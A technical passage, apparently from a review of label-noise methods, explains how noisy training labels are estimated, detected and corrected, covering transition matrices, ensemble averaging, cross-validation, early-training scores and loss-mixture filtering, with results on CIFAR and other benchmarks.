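In the last row, the estimate fails completely. With the true matrix, accuracy almost equals the 68.8% that the same method reached without added noise, so the labels still contained the necessary information. The anchor search cannot work here. One group consists of beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. At a flip rate of 60%, a beaver has a 40% chance of being labelled "beaver", while a whale has a 60% chance. The picture most likely to be labelled "beaver" is therefore a whale, and the search takes it as the anchor for beavers.

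The search therefore works only if each label is more common on its own class than on any other. Researchers often make the related assumption that correct labels outnumber wrong ones within each class, but this is not always true of real annotations. When Wei and colleagues had workers label CIFAR-100, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. The search could still work for such a class if no other class receives its correct label more often.

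The data may also contain no anchor points. If the clearest truck in the data has only a 0.9 probability of being a truck, the probability that it is labelled "truck" is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.64. The method would then estimate that annotators mislabel 36% of trucks, when the real figure is 30%.

Patrini and colleagues consider the second assumption, that the network is accurate, harder to justify. The search picks out extreme outputs, which are often the least reliable. A network that has memorised its training labels gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1, so the estimated matrix shows no label errors. The estimator was especially poor on CIFAR-100, possibly because there are few images per class.

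Inverting the matrix can produce impossible or unreliable probabilities. If the scoring model returns 0.25 for "automobile" in the example above, the formula gives a clean probability of −0.08, which is impossible and means that either the score or the matrix is wrong. When annotators treat two classes almost alike, small errors in the scores become large errors in the clean probabilities. If they treat them exactly alike, the matrix has no inverse, because the labels contain no information that separates the two classes. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending the matrix with one that represents perfect annotators. This makes the inversion more stable but assumes that errors are rarer than the estimate implies.

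A full noise matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 unknown entries. Novello and Tonello study a special case in which annotators assign the wrong label j at the same rate e_j whatever the true class, so 100 numbers are enough. The classifier's probability for each label i is then the clean probability times a constant, plus e_i, so subtracting e_i puts the classes back in the right order. This noise model suits annotators who overuse certain labels, but it cannot represent confusion between two particular classes, such as trucks and automobiles.

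### Errors that depend on the picture

Under instance-dependent noise, an anchor point gives the error rates for only that one picture. Some weaker conclusions still hold if the error rates stay within limits. Menon and colleagues assume that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 for every picture. If they add up to 1 for some picture, its label gives no information about its true class.

Suppose also that the two flip rates are equal for each picture, though they may differ between pictures. With f(x) for this shared rate,

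P(ỹ = 1 | x) − ½ = [1 − 2f(x)] × [P(y = 1 | x) − ½]

Both sides have the same sign, so a given-label probability above 0.5 still means that the label names the more probable class. Menon and colleagues prove that this works only for a cut at 0.5. Any other cut on the clean probabilities corresponds to a cut on the scores that varies with f(x). They also prove that a classifier's excess error over the ideal classifier on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times its excess error on the recorded labels, where f_max is the largest value of f. If f_max is 40%, that factor is 5.

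Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, let the two rates differ but need an upper bound on each. Let u₁ be the highest rate at which any picture of class 1 receives label 0, and u₀ the highest rate in the other direction. If class 1 has a clean probability of at least ½, label 1 must have a probability of at least (1 − u₁)/2, because annotators label at least a share 1 − u₁ of those cases correctly. Turning this around gives the first of two rules, and the second follows in the same way:

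- If P(ỹ = 1 | x) < (1 − u₁)/2, class 0 is the more probable class.
- If P(ỹ = 1 | x) > (1 + u₀)/2, class 1 is the more probable class.

Cheng and colleagues call an example "distilled" if its label is the one the ideal classifier would choose. They can use the rules to assign such labels without knowing the flip rate for any particular picture. If both bounds are 0.3, the rules assign labels when the probability is below 0.35 or above 0.65, but not in between. If both bounds are 0.49, the range with no assigned label widens to about 0.26 to 0.75.

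Leaving out the middle band can reduce accuracy, because it contains the ambiguous examples that show a classifier where to draw the boundary. On a two-class image data set with flip rates of up to 40%, a simple classifier reached 74.7% accuracy when trained on all the noisy data, but only 71.9% when trained on the distilled examples alone. The researchers then obtained clean labels for 20 randomly chosen examples from the middle band and reweighted the training set to resemble the original data, which raised accuracy to 78.3%. Adding the same 20 labels to the noisy data gave only 75.0%, while training on fully clean data gave 83.1%. On handwritten sixes and eights, which are much easier to separate, training on the distilled examples alone raised accuracy from 82.8% to 87.8%.

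The bounds u₁ and u₀ are rarely known. A picture's own label probabilities give an upper limit on its flip rates, but substituting that limit into the first rule would require a probability to be smaller than half of itself, which is impossible. Cheng and colleagues therefore average the limits over a picture's ten nearest neighbours. On the same image data, this gave 76.9% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when the bounds were known.

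### Correcting labels with a likelihood ratio

Zheng and colleagues also try to recover the label that the ideal classifier would choose, but they assume class-conditional noise. They divide the probability that the network assigns to the given label by the highest probability it assigns to any class. If this likelihood ratio falls below a threshold δ, they replace the label with the network's most probable class.

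The truck picture labelled "automobile" has a ratio of 0.12/0.85 = 0.14, so its label becomes "truck". If the probabilities were 0.50 for truck and 0.45 for automobile, the ratio would be 0.90 and the picture would keep its label unless δ was above 0.90. Zheng and colleagues set δ slightly below 1 in their experiments. The ratio has an advantage over the bare probability when there are many classes. Among 100 classes, a label with a probability of 0.12 may be the most probable one, in which case the ratio is 1 and the label stays.

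These corrections can also introduce errors, because the ideal classifier's choice can differ from the true label. If 60% of a set of equally blurred pictures show automobiles and 40% show trucks, the ideal classifier labels them all "automobile", so correcting the labels to match it mislabels the trucks. Cheng and colleagues' distilled labels have the same limitation.

The error bound mentioned in the previous section limits how often a low score accompanies a label that agrees with the ideal choice. For two classes, the share of examples with both properties is at most

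C × [ε / (1 − γ₁ − γ₀)]^λ

Here γ₁ and γ₀ are the two flip rates, and ε is the largest error in the network's estimates of p(ỹ|x). C and λ describe how many examples lie near the boundary between the classes. Zheng and colleagues assume that the share of examples whose clean probability lies within t of ½ is at most C × t^λ, at least for small t. They estimated C = 0.23 and λ = 1.04 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using the gap between the two most probable classes.

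If a two-class problem had the same constants and ε were 0.05, the bound would be 1.7% of the whole data set at flip rates of 20% and 5.4% at flip rates of 40%. If only 10% of the examples scored below the threshold, a bound of 1.7% would still allow one in six of them to carry the ideal label. Since ε is the largest error anywhere, a few badly misjudged pictures are enough to make the bound useless, even if the network is accurate on average.

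Unlike dropping labels, replacing them can also exchange one wrong label for another. This happens when the ideal label is neither the given label nor the network's top class. The guarantee for corrected labels subtracts the probability of this case.

Zheng and colleagues built the test into training. The network first learns from the original labels, for about 30 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, and then the test repeatedly corrects the labels as training continues. With 40% uniform noise, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.1% to 88.7%, but with 80% noise only from 47.6% to 49.2%. On Clothing1M, a million images of clothes with naturally occurring label errors, accuracy rose from 68.9% to over 71%. This suggests the method tolerates some noise that is not class-conditional, a case the theory does not cover.

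### Testing for class-conditional noise

Uniform noise leaves the ranking of the labels intact, but class-conditional noise can reverse it, so knowing which one a data set contains would be useful. Poyiadzi and colleagues designed a statistical test to distinguish them when there are two classes. The test requires examples for which even an expert could not say which class is more likely.

Such an example has a clean probability of ½. Uniform noise doesn't change this value, because equal numbers of labels flip in each direction. Class-conditional noise changes it to (1 − γ₁ + γ₀)/2. This is why the annotators in the previous section, who mislabelled 10% of automobiles and 30% of trucks, labelled the blurred picture "automobile" with probability 0.60.

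The test fits a logistic regression, a classifier that outputs probabilities, to the recorded labels and averages its predictions for the toss-up examples. If the average is further from 0.5 than chance would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the noise is uniform. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 training examples, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that the test detected unequal flip rates more often when the data set was larger, the rates differed more or the expert supplied more toss-up examples. Examples that were only approximately toss-ups led to more false alarms, though using more of them reduced the problem.

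A data set that passes the test may have uniform noise at any rate, including zero. The calculation also assumes that logistic regression describes the recorded labels exactly, but uniform noise breaks this assumption. At a flip rate of 20%, the true probabilities of the recorded labels level off at 0.2 and 0.8, while a logistic curve continues towards 0 and 1. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge the risk and point to a standard adjustment.

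The test cannot detect instance-dependent noise. Its designers suggest extending it with examples whose clean probabilities are known to be 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Under class-conditional noise, the probabilities of their recorded labels should lie on a straight line, so a clear bend would indicate that the flip rates vary between pictures. Suitable examples would be hard to find because an expert would have to judge degrees of ambiguity quite precisely.

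### What kind of errors people make

Human labelling errors are far from uniform. Li and colleagues report that 35% of the wrong human labels in CIFAR-100N, Wei and colleagues' relabelled version of CIFAR-100, are classes from the same group as the true one. Each group has five classes, so uniform noise would put only about 4% of wrong labels (4 in 99) in that group. In CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues found that trucks and automobiles were mislabelled as each other at rates of roughly 25 to 30%, and that mislabelled animals were mostly given the names of other animals. These patterns are evidence against uniform noise but not against class-conditional noise, because a transition matrix can represent all of them.

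Wei and colleagues tested whether the noise in CIFAR-10N's human labels is class-conditional by comparing how labels flip among pictures of the same class that have different visual features. If it were, the flip rates would differ only by chance. They concluded that the noise is instance-dependent. Each class has 5,000 training pictures, so a test can detect fairly small differences, and its result doesn't measure how inaccurate a single matrix of flip rates would be for filtering.

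In a more recent study, Islam and colleagues compared the labels that classifiers gave to degraded CIFAR-10 images with the disagreements among people who labelled the originals. For some kinds of degradation, though not all, the classifiers' labels resembled the human ones more closely than the labels in an earlier artificial benchmark for instance-dependent noise did. This fits the idea that people err where the picture is unclear, but the evidence is less direct because classifiers, not people, labelled the degraded images.

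A filter is also more likely to miss errors on unclear images. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each image, and drew one of those labels at random for each image. Their detection method found 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of the people had chosen the true class, but only 11 to 18% on images with less agreement.

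## Averaging over many classifiers instead of trusting one

The formulas so far treat p(ỹ|x), the probability of the recorded label given the picture, as known. In practice, one trained classifier h estimates it, and another classifier trained on the same data would give a different estimate. Suppose the network that gave the truck picture a probability of 0.12 for "automobile" gives it 0.35 after retraining from another random starting point. The picture and its label have not changed, so the new probability is not evidence about whether the label is correct. But a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would drop the picture after the first run and keep it after the second.

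Predictions tend to be least stable for mislabelled examples, which are the ones a filter is meant to find. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Label Denoising through Cross-Model Agreement*, replaced 40% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random ones and trained several kinds of network on the result. The networks disagreed more often about examples with corrupted labels than about clean ones, and so did two copies of the same network that differed only in their random seed.

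This instability affects how many errors a filter finds. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) used two image sets, of 150 and 500 images, in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Each of 50 sampled versions of a network ranked the examples by how strongly each one influences the network's own prediction for it, rather than by p(ỹ|x, h). The share of wrong labels near the top of the list varied widely between versions, though probably more than it would on a full-sized data set.

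### The sum over hypotheses

The Bayesian remedy is to treat the classifier itself as unknown. With T for the training set, the given-label probability becomes an average over all hypotheses:

p(ỹ | x, T) = Σ_h p(ỹ | x, h) × p(h | T)

The weight p(h|T) is the posterior probability of the hypothesis, meaning its probability given the training data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(T|h) × p(h). The factor p(T|h) measures how well the hypothesis predicts the training labels, and the prior p(h) is its plausibility before anyone looks at the data.

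Smith and Martinez write the sum with the prior p(h) as the weight in both their 2013 evaluation and their 2014 papers. The 2013 paper uses p(h|T) earlier, to describe how a learning algorithm finds the single most probable hypothesis, but omits the T from the average.

Weighting classifiers by the posterior instead of the prior can change the average a lot. Suppose two classifiers are equally plausible beforehand, and one gives a picture's label a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.1. The prior weights are one half each, however much data there is, so the prior-weighted average is 0.35. If the first classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 on each of ten other training examples, and the second gives it 0.7, the likelihoods are 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 and 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. The posterior weights are then 0.79 and 0.21, and the average is 0.50. With 100 such examples, the first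 classifier would be about 630,000 times as probable as the second, and the average would be almost exactly 0.6.

If T includes the label being checked, hypotheses that fit that label gain posterior weight, which raises the label's own estimated probability of being correct. In the example with ten other labels, adding the picture to T raises the average from 0.50 to 0.58. Cross-validation avoids this by leaving each example out of the training data for the classifiers that score it.

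Even the exact sum would be only the given-label probability. Converting it to the probability that the label is correct still requires the annotators' error rates.

### Nine classifiers in place of all of them

Smith and Martinez call the sum infeasible for three reasons. First, there are infinitely many hypotheses to add up, because the weights of a neural network are continuous. Second, the probability p(h) is hard to calculate, because that would require quantifying how plausible a particular decision tree is compared with, say, a particular neural network. The posterior is no easier to calculate, because normalising it requires another sum over all hypotheses. Third, many learning algorithms output only a class, not probabilities.

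Smith and Martinez instead use a small set of classifiers that differ from one another as much as possible. They began with 20 learning algorithms from Weka, a collection of machine-learning software, all at default settings. For each pair, they measured the classifier output difference, which is the probability that the two predict different classes. This measure also counts cases in which both classifiers are wrong but predict different classes, which they describe as an advantage over other measures of diversity.

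They then grouped the algorithms by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar ones first and continues until all of them are in one tree. They cut the tree at a difference of 0.18, which left nine groups, and kept one algorithm from each. The nine are a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees combined), naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), two algorithms that learn lists of rules, and three that classify an example by its similarity to stored examples.

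The clustering is meant to keep near-duplicates from distorting an equal vote. If three of the nine algorithms always made the same predictions, one hypothesis would carry a third of the weight. Strict Bayesian averaging does not discount hypotheses for being similar, so if many probable hypotheses agree about a picture, their agreement should count in full. Choosing for diversity instead spreads the sample over the space of hypotheses, regardless of how probable they are.

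Each of the nine trained classifiers gets a weight of 1/9, and every other hypothesis gets zero. These weights can't be a prior, because the nine classifiers exist only after training on T. They are better understood as a very rough posterior that doesn't depend on how well each classifier fits the data once it is trained. For example, locally weighted learning and the random forest get equal votes, although they averaged 72.8% and 82.3% accuracy across the 2013 data sets.

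Finally, each classifier casts a vote instead of giving a probability, contributing 1 if it predicts the given label and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of the nine classifiers that agree with the label. It no longer reflects whether a classifier rejected the label narrowly or clearly.

Suppose six of the nine classifiers reject the label "automobile". The score is 3/9, or 0.33, and the share of rejections is 67%. Smith and Martinez tried three cut-offs on that share:

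| Rejections required | Number out of nine | Picture with six rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | dropped |
| 70% | 7 | kept |
| 90% | 9 | kept |

With nine voters, the 90% rule requires all nine to reject the label, since eight rejections come to only 89%. In 2013 Smith and Martinez chose the cut-off for each data set by the resulting accuracy. In 2014 they used 50%, which they had found to work well in general. They also used the same score as a training weight, without a cut-off, in which case the picture would stay in the data with a weight of 0.33.

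### Majority and consensus

The choice of cut-off goes back to Brodley and Friedl, who built filters from a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. Their majority filter drops an example if at least two of the three predict a different label, and their consensus filter drops it only if all three do. They tested both filters on satellite data labelled by type of land cover, after flipping 20% of the labels within pairs of easily confused classes. This left an average of 435 of the 3,063 training labels wrong.

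| Filter | Labels dropped | Of these, wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 969 | 331 | 34% | 76% |
| Majority of three | 895 | 357 | 40% | 82% |
| Consensus of three | 446 | 253 | 57% | 58% |

The majority filter beats the single classifier on both measures, while the consensus filter gains precision but loses recall. These precision figures are too low if the original data already contained errors, because only the deliberately flipped labels count as wrong. Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus when data are scarce and a majority vote when they are plentiful. They also expect consensus to discard fewer exceptions, such as the correctly labelled truck seen from above, because it keeps an example if even one algorithm learns it.

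Their analysis shows how the number of classifiers matters. If each of m classifiers rejects a correct label with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b, and their errors are independent, then a consensus filter

- drops a correct label with probability a^m
- keeps a wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − b)^m

The nearest-neighbour filter kept 24% of the wrong labels. If every classifier had that rate and erred independently, a filter that removed an example only when all of them rejected its label would keep 56% of the wrong labels with three classifiers and 92% with nine. Requiring unanimity could therefore be nearly useless with nine classifiers, even though it is only cautious with three.

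Real classifiers do not make errors independently. Trained on the same noisy land-cover labels, the three algorithms misclassified 24%, 32% and 24% of the test examples. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on just under 2% of examples, but the consensus filter dropped 7% of the correct labels. The overlap also helped the filter remove wrong labels. It kept 42% of them, compared with the 56% expected if errors were independent.

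### Approximating the average with neural networks

Neural networks output probabilities, so votes are unnecessary. The remaining problem is to represent the posterior over the networks' weights, which researchers mostly do in one of three ways.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) mentions shuffling the data and varying the training settings as further ways to make the copies differ. Training five copies takes about five times as much computation as training one.

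Dropout sampling, usually called Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Leaving it on at prediction time makes each pass through the network slightly different, and the average over several passes is used in place of the average over hypotheses. It is doubtful that these passes sample anything like a posterior. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) argues that a credible posterior has to depend on the training data, so it is safer to regard the result as an ordinary ensemble if the dropout rate has not been tuned on those data. The 2016 paper on deep ensembles found that dropout sampling could be confidently wrong in cases where ensembles were more robust.

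The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values. It is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. The method needs no retraining, but it does need the curvature of the loss, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries, so practitioners approximate it. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that the results depend on the quality of that estimate. The distribution also covers only classifiers close to one trained solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can end up far apart.

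Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) tested dropout sampling directly on label errors in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*. They added artificial errors between similar classes to four image collections and ran confident learning twice, once with ordinary probabilities and once with the average of five dropout passes. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the mean F1 across error rates of 5, 10 and 20% from 55.2% to 62.8%. The gains on the other three collections were between 1 and 4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from dropping fewer correct labels. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, precision rose from 34% to 47% while recall fell from 92% to 89%.

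The same experiments suggest that averaging the probabilities before detection usually works better than voting afterwards. When Jakubik and colleagues ran the detection separately on each of the five passes and dropped the labels that a majority flagged, F1 on CIFAR-10 was only 58.2%. Averaging first was also better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and about equal on MNIST, where nearly every method did well.

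Averaging one network's predictions over the course of its training takes even less computation. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compared this with using only the predictions from the last epoch, or pass through the data. Each filter flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each filter missed when it ranked examples by the predicted probability of their given labels.

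| Data set | Last epoch only | Probabilities averaged over epochs | Network weights averaged over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 33.9 | 25.2 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 15.8 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| Clothing1M | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Food-101N (photographs of food) | 43.8 | 33.1 | 44.7 |

Averaging the probabilities helped a great deal on two data sets and hardly at all on the others. The last column gives a control, in which averaging the weights produces a single network and therefore a single hypothesis. This brought little or no improvement.

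However, some of the gain comes from including early epochs, before the network has memorised the wrong labels, rather than from Bayesian averaging. The benchmark's results for a related score, the gap between the network's raw outputs for the given label and for the highest-scoring other label, roughly separate the two effects. On the majority labels of CIFAR-10N, averaging this gap over epochs cut the missed share from 33.4% to 23.9%. With networks that had never trained on the example they were scoring, and so could not have memorised its label, averaging cut the missed share from 29.9% to 25.7%. A good part of the benefit, though less than half of it here, therefore remained without memorisation.

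Averaging probabilities, unlike voting, lets a classifier that usually outputs values near 0 or 1 dominate one whose values stay near the middle, whether or not the first is more accurate. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* therefore adjusts each classifier's probabilities separately to match observed frequencies before averaging them, so that all the classifiers share a common scale.

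Other methods use agreement between models more directly. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) flags a label only if two models both predict another class with high confidence, which is in effect a consensus filter that also uses probabilities. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) averages class probabilities over several language models and several wordings of the prompt, then flags a label if the average gives high confidence to a different class.

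The evidence for averaging is mixed. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) studied a related task, predicting when a classifier's own output is wrong, on six data sets. Ensembles of three networks classified more accurately than single networks, but after accounting for that difference in accuracy, they were not consistently better at detecting mistakes than one network's plain probabilities. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that no fixed way of combining whole detection methods is reliable across data sets, and instead learns how much weight to give each detector on each data set.

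### Errors that all the classifiers share

Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that differs between classifiers. If the scores of m classifiers each vary around their common mean with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging nine classifiers reduces the variance to 56% of that of a single classifier, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error in the classifiers' common mean.

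Averaging does not remove systematic labelling errors, because they are part of that common mean. If annotators called every pickup truck an automobile, as in the earlier example, all nine classifiers would learn the rule, and the wrong labels would score 9/9. The averaging would have worked as intended, since annotators do give such pictures that label. Similarly, Brodley and Friedl point out that if all the classifiers miss the same wrong labels, a majority filter misses exactly as many as a single classifier.

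Voting can make matters worse, because it helps only if each classifier catches more than half of the wrong labels. In the audit of scanned documents reported in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the best model disagreed with the label on only 38% of the pages whose labels the reviewers had judged wrong or unsure. Three independent classifiers that each miss 62% of the wrong labels would miss 68% by majority vote.

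Classifiers can also reject the same labels because they share limitations. One of Brodley and Friedl's data sets ranks days by the severity of bush fires, from 1 for no fire to 8. Before they had added any errors, the majority filter removed all but about 49 of the 972 training examples of days with a fire, and the consensus filter flagged almost all of the 972. Brodley and Friedl suspected either that the ten recorded measurements, such as temperature and wind speed, could not distinguish the severity levels or that the rankings were too subjective. Training more classifiers on the same ten measurements could not have shown which explanation was correct.

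## Getting probabilities from a model that has not memorised the labels

Averaging classifiers does not help if they have all memorised the labels, meaning that each has fitted individual training labels, including wrong ones, until it predicts them confidently. If nine networks have each memorised the label "automobile" for the truck picture, they all give that label a probability close to 1, so the average is also close to 1.

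Ordinary training causes this because it lowers the loss on every example, whether or not the label is correct. The usual loss is −log p(ỹ|x), where p(ỹ|x) is the probability the model assigns to the given label. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability that a filter later treats as evidence for the label. For the truck picture, raising the probability from 0.12 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 2.12 to 0.01. Song and colleagues cite work in which deep networks fitted entire training sets, whatever share of the labels was corrupted. They say that dropout, data augmentation and other common measures against overfitting do not fully prevent this.

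### How quickly networks memorise wrong labels

Neural networks take time to memorise wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, trained on data with label-noise rates from 20 to 80%. After five epochs, they predicted the true class for 83 to 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, they had memorised 96 to 98% of the wrong labels.

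Li and colleagues measured the effect on a simple filter. They took ViT-S, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on noisy versions of CIFAR-10. They counted the training examples whose predicted class differed from the given label. This is Brodley and Friedl's rule without cross-validation. All figures are percentages of the examples they checked.

| | CIFAR-10N, majority label | CIFAR-10N, one worker | 20% symmetric noise | CIFAR-10N, worst label | 60% symmetric noise |
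|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels actually wrong | 8.3 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 39.4 | 58.4 |
| Disagreement after 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 39.5 | 61.0 |
| Disagreement after 40 epochs | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

After two epochs, the count was within 2.6 percentage points of the true error rate in every column, but after 40 epochs it made the data look almost clean.

The ranking of the labels deteriorates less than the count. A common measure of a ranking is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, ranking by loss had an AUC of 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after 40. After 40 epochs, the memorised wrong labels still tended to have slightly larger losses than the correct ones, but a rule that drops misclassified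 examples would have found almost none of the wrong labels.

### Cross-validation

The standard remedy is cross-validation, because a model cannot have memorised a label that was absent from its training data. A variant trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages each example's predicted probabilities over the models that were not trained on it.

Splitting the data into k parts, or folds, requires training k extra networks. Li and colleagues used four folds and trained each network for ten epochs, which took about six minutes per network on CIFAR.

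Cross-validation keeps a model from memorising the label it scores, but the model still learns from the wrong labels in the other folds. It also makes ordinary mistakes on new pictures, so the rate at which its predictions disagreed with the held-out labels overstated the noise rate by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The held-out pictures also have to resemble the training pictures. Random folds ensure this, but a separately collected set may not. When Li and colleagues added moderate random noise to the pixels of the held-out images, disagreement overstated the noise rate by 13 to 19 points, even though the training labels had not changed.

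A more basic weakness is that cross-validated probabilities are worse at identifying wrong labels when the errors follow a pattern. Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to one similar class. The cross-validated probability of the given label then separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of only 0.691. The AUC was 0.967 with 60% symmetric noise, where many more labels were wrong but the errors were spread randomly across classes.

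The difference follows from the formulas for p(ỹ|x). For a picture whose true class is clear, a perfect model of the patterned labels assigns probability 0.6 to a correct label and 0.4 to a wrong one, so modest estimation errors can reverse their order. Under the symmetric noise, a correct label gets 0.4, but each of the 99 wrong labels gets only 0.006. Leaving examples out of training doesn't help with the patterned errors, because the model learns the pattern from the other folds.

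### When in-sample filtering did better

A 2013 evaluation by Smith and Martinez seems to contradict the case for cross-validation. They ran the filters once with classifiers trained on the whole training set and once with two- to five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation lowered final accuracy, often significantly, for the single-algorithm filters and the ensemble filter.

Most of the examples that cross-validation discarded probably had correct labels. The nine algorithms averaged between 73 and 82% accuracy on new examples, so a cross-validated filter that uses one of them discards roughly 18 to 27% of the data. Smith and Martinez had added no artificial errors and estimated that only 9 of their 54 data sets contained more than 10% noisy examples. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on the examples it trained on, so an in-sample filter removes fewer examples.

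Some of the data sets also had fewer than 100 examples, and two-fold cross-validation trains a filter on only half of those.

A naive Bayes classifier is too simple to memorise arbitrary labels, so its errors on its own training data can still help identify wrong labels. A deep network that has fitted its training data makes almost no errors on it. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the in-sample filter would have dropped at most 1.9% of the examples after 40 epochs, even when 58% of the labels were wrong. The 2013 result is therefore a poor guide for deep networks trained that long.

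One filter in the study did benefit from cross-validation. This adaptive filter builds its set of classifiers by repeatedly adding the one that most improves accuracy on a validation set. Smith and Martinez suspect that this search overfits the training data, and using predictions on left-out examples may have limited the effect of the overfitting.

### Scores from early in training

Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to score the examples after a few epochs, before the network has memorised many labels. The next table gives AUCs from Li and colleagues' experiments with ViT-S. Ranking by loss is the same as ranking by given-label probability, so the columns differ only in the model used for scoring.

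| Labels | Four-fold cross-validation | Same network after 2 epochs | Same network after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.799 |

Two epochs of training did slightly better than four complete extra training runs and used a small fraction of the compute. However, ViT-S had already learned useful features from ImageNet, so it learned far more about CIFAR-10 in two epochs than a network starting from random weights would.

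The main weakness is that a network at this stage hasn't yet learned the harder correct examples either. About 5% of the CIFAR-10H labels that Li and colleagues used were wrong, but after two epochs the network's predictions differed from 27% of all the labels. On clean CIFAR-100 they differed from 8.8%. Dropping every misclassified example can therefore remove many correct ones, even when the early scores rank labels well.

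It is also hard to know when to stop training. When Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 1,000 species and replaced 40% of the labels at random, the network had fitted 5% of the wrong labels after five epochs and 99% after ten. When the wrong labels came from related species instead, it had fitted 23% of them after two epochs.

Picking the epoch with the best test accuracy is not a safe rule. It would have worked for the multilayer perceptrons above, whose accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. But *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a fifth of the labels randomised, and the larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels. A scoring model chosen by test accuracy would have given those labels high scores.

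Early scores rely on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones, which is common but not universal. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes this usual order in language models trained on sums, some with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models initially gave the correct answers even to these sums, and began to reproduce the wrong ones only after about 5,000 training steps. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse order in small networks when each training step used the whole data set rather than a small batch. Wrong labels can then produce a stronger training signal per example, so the networks fitted them faster at first, which would make an early score misleading. Most deep networks train on small batches, so this exception matters little in practice.

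### Splitting the losses into two groups

*ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the idea that examples with consistently small losses are very likely to have correct labels the "small-loss hypothesis". If it holds, a histogram of the losses partway through training should show two overlapping humps, with mostly correct labels in the low one and mostly wrong labels in the high one. A two-component Gaussian mixture describes each hump by a bell curve with its own mean μ, standard deviation σ and share π of the examples. The fitting procedure alternates between computing how likely each example is to belong to each curve and adjusting the curves to match. The score of an example with loss ℓ is its posterior probability of belonging to the low-loss curve:

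P(low | ℓ) = π_L N(ℓ; μ_L, σ_L) / [π_L N(ℓ; μ_L, σ_L) + π_H N(ℓ; μ_H, σ_H)]

Here N is the height of a bell curve at ℓ, and L and H stand for low and high. Suppose 80% of the examples belong to a low-loss curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the rest to a high-loss curve with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. An example whose given-label probability is 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a score of 0.74. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 and the score drops to 0.06. The method thus finds a dividing line, here between 0.4 and 0.5, without needing a preset threshold or noise rate. It requires almost no computation beyond the losses.

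The posterior is reliable only to the extent that one component of the mixture matches the losses of correct labels and the other matches those of wrong labels. A two-component mixture splits the data in two even if every label is correct, and the high-loss group then consists of difficult examples. After the model has memorised the wrong labels, their losses overlap with those of correct labels, so the split has little to do with labelling errors.

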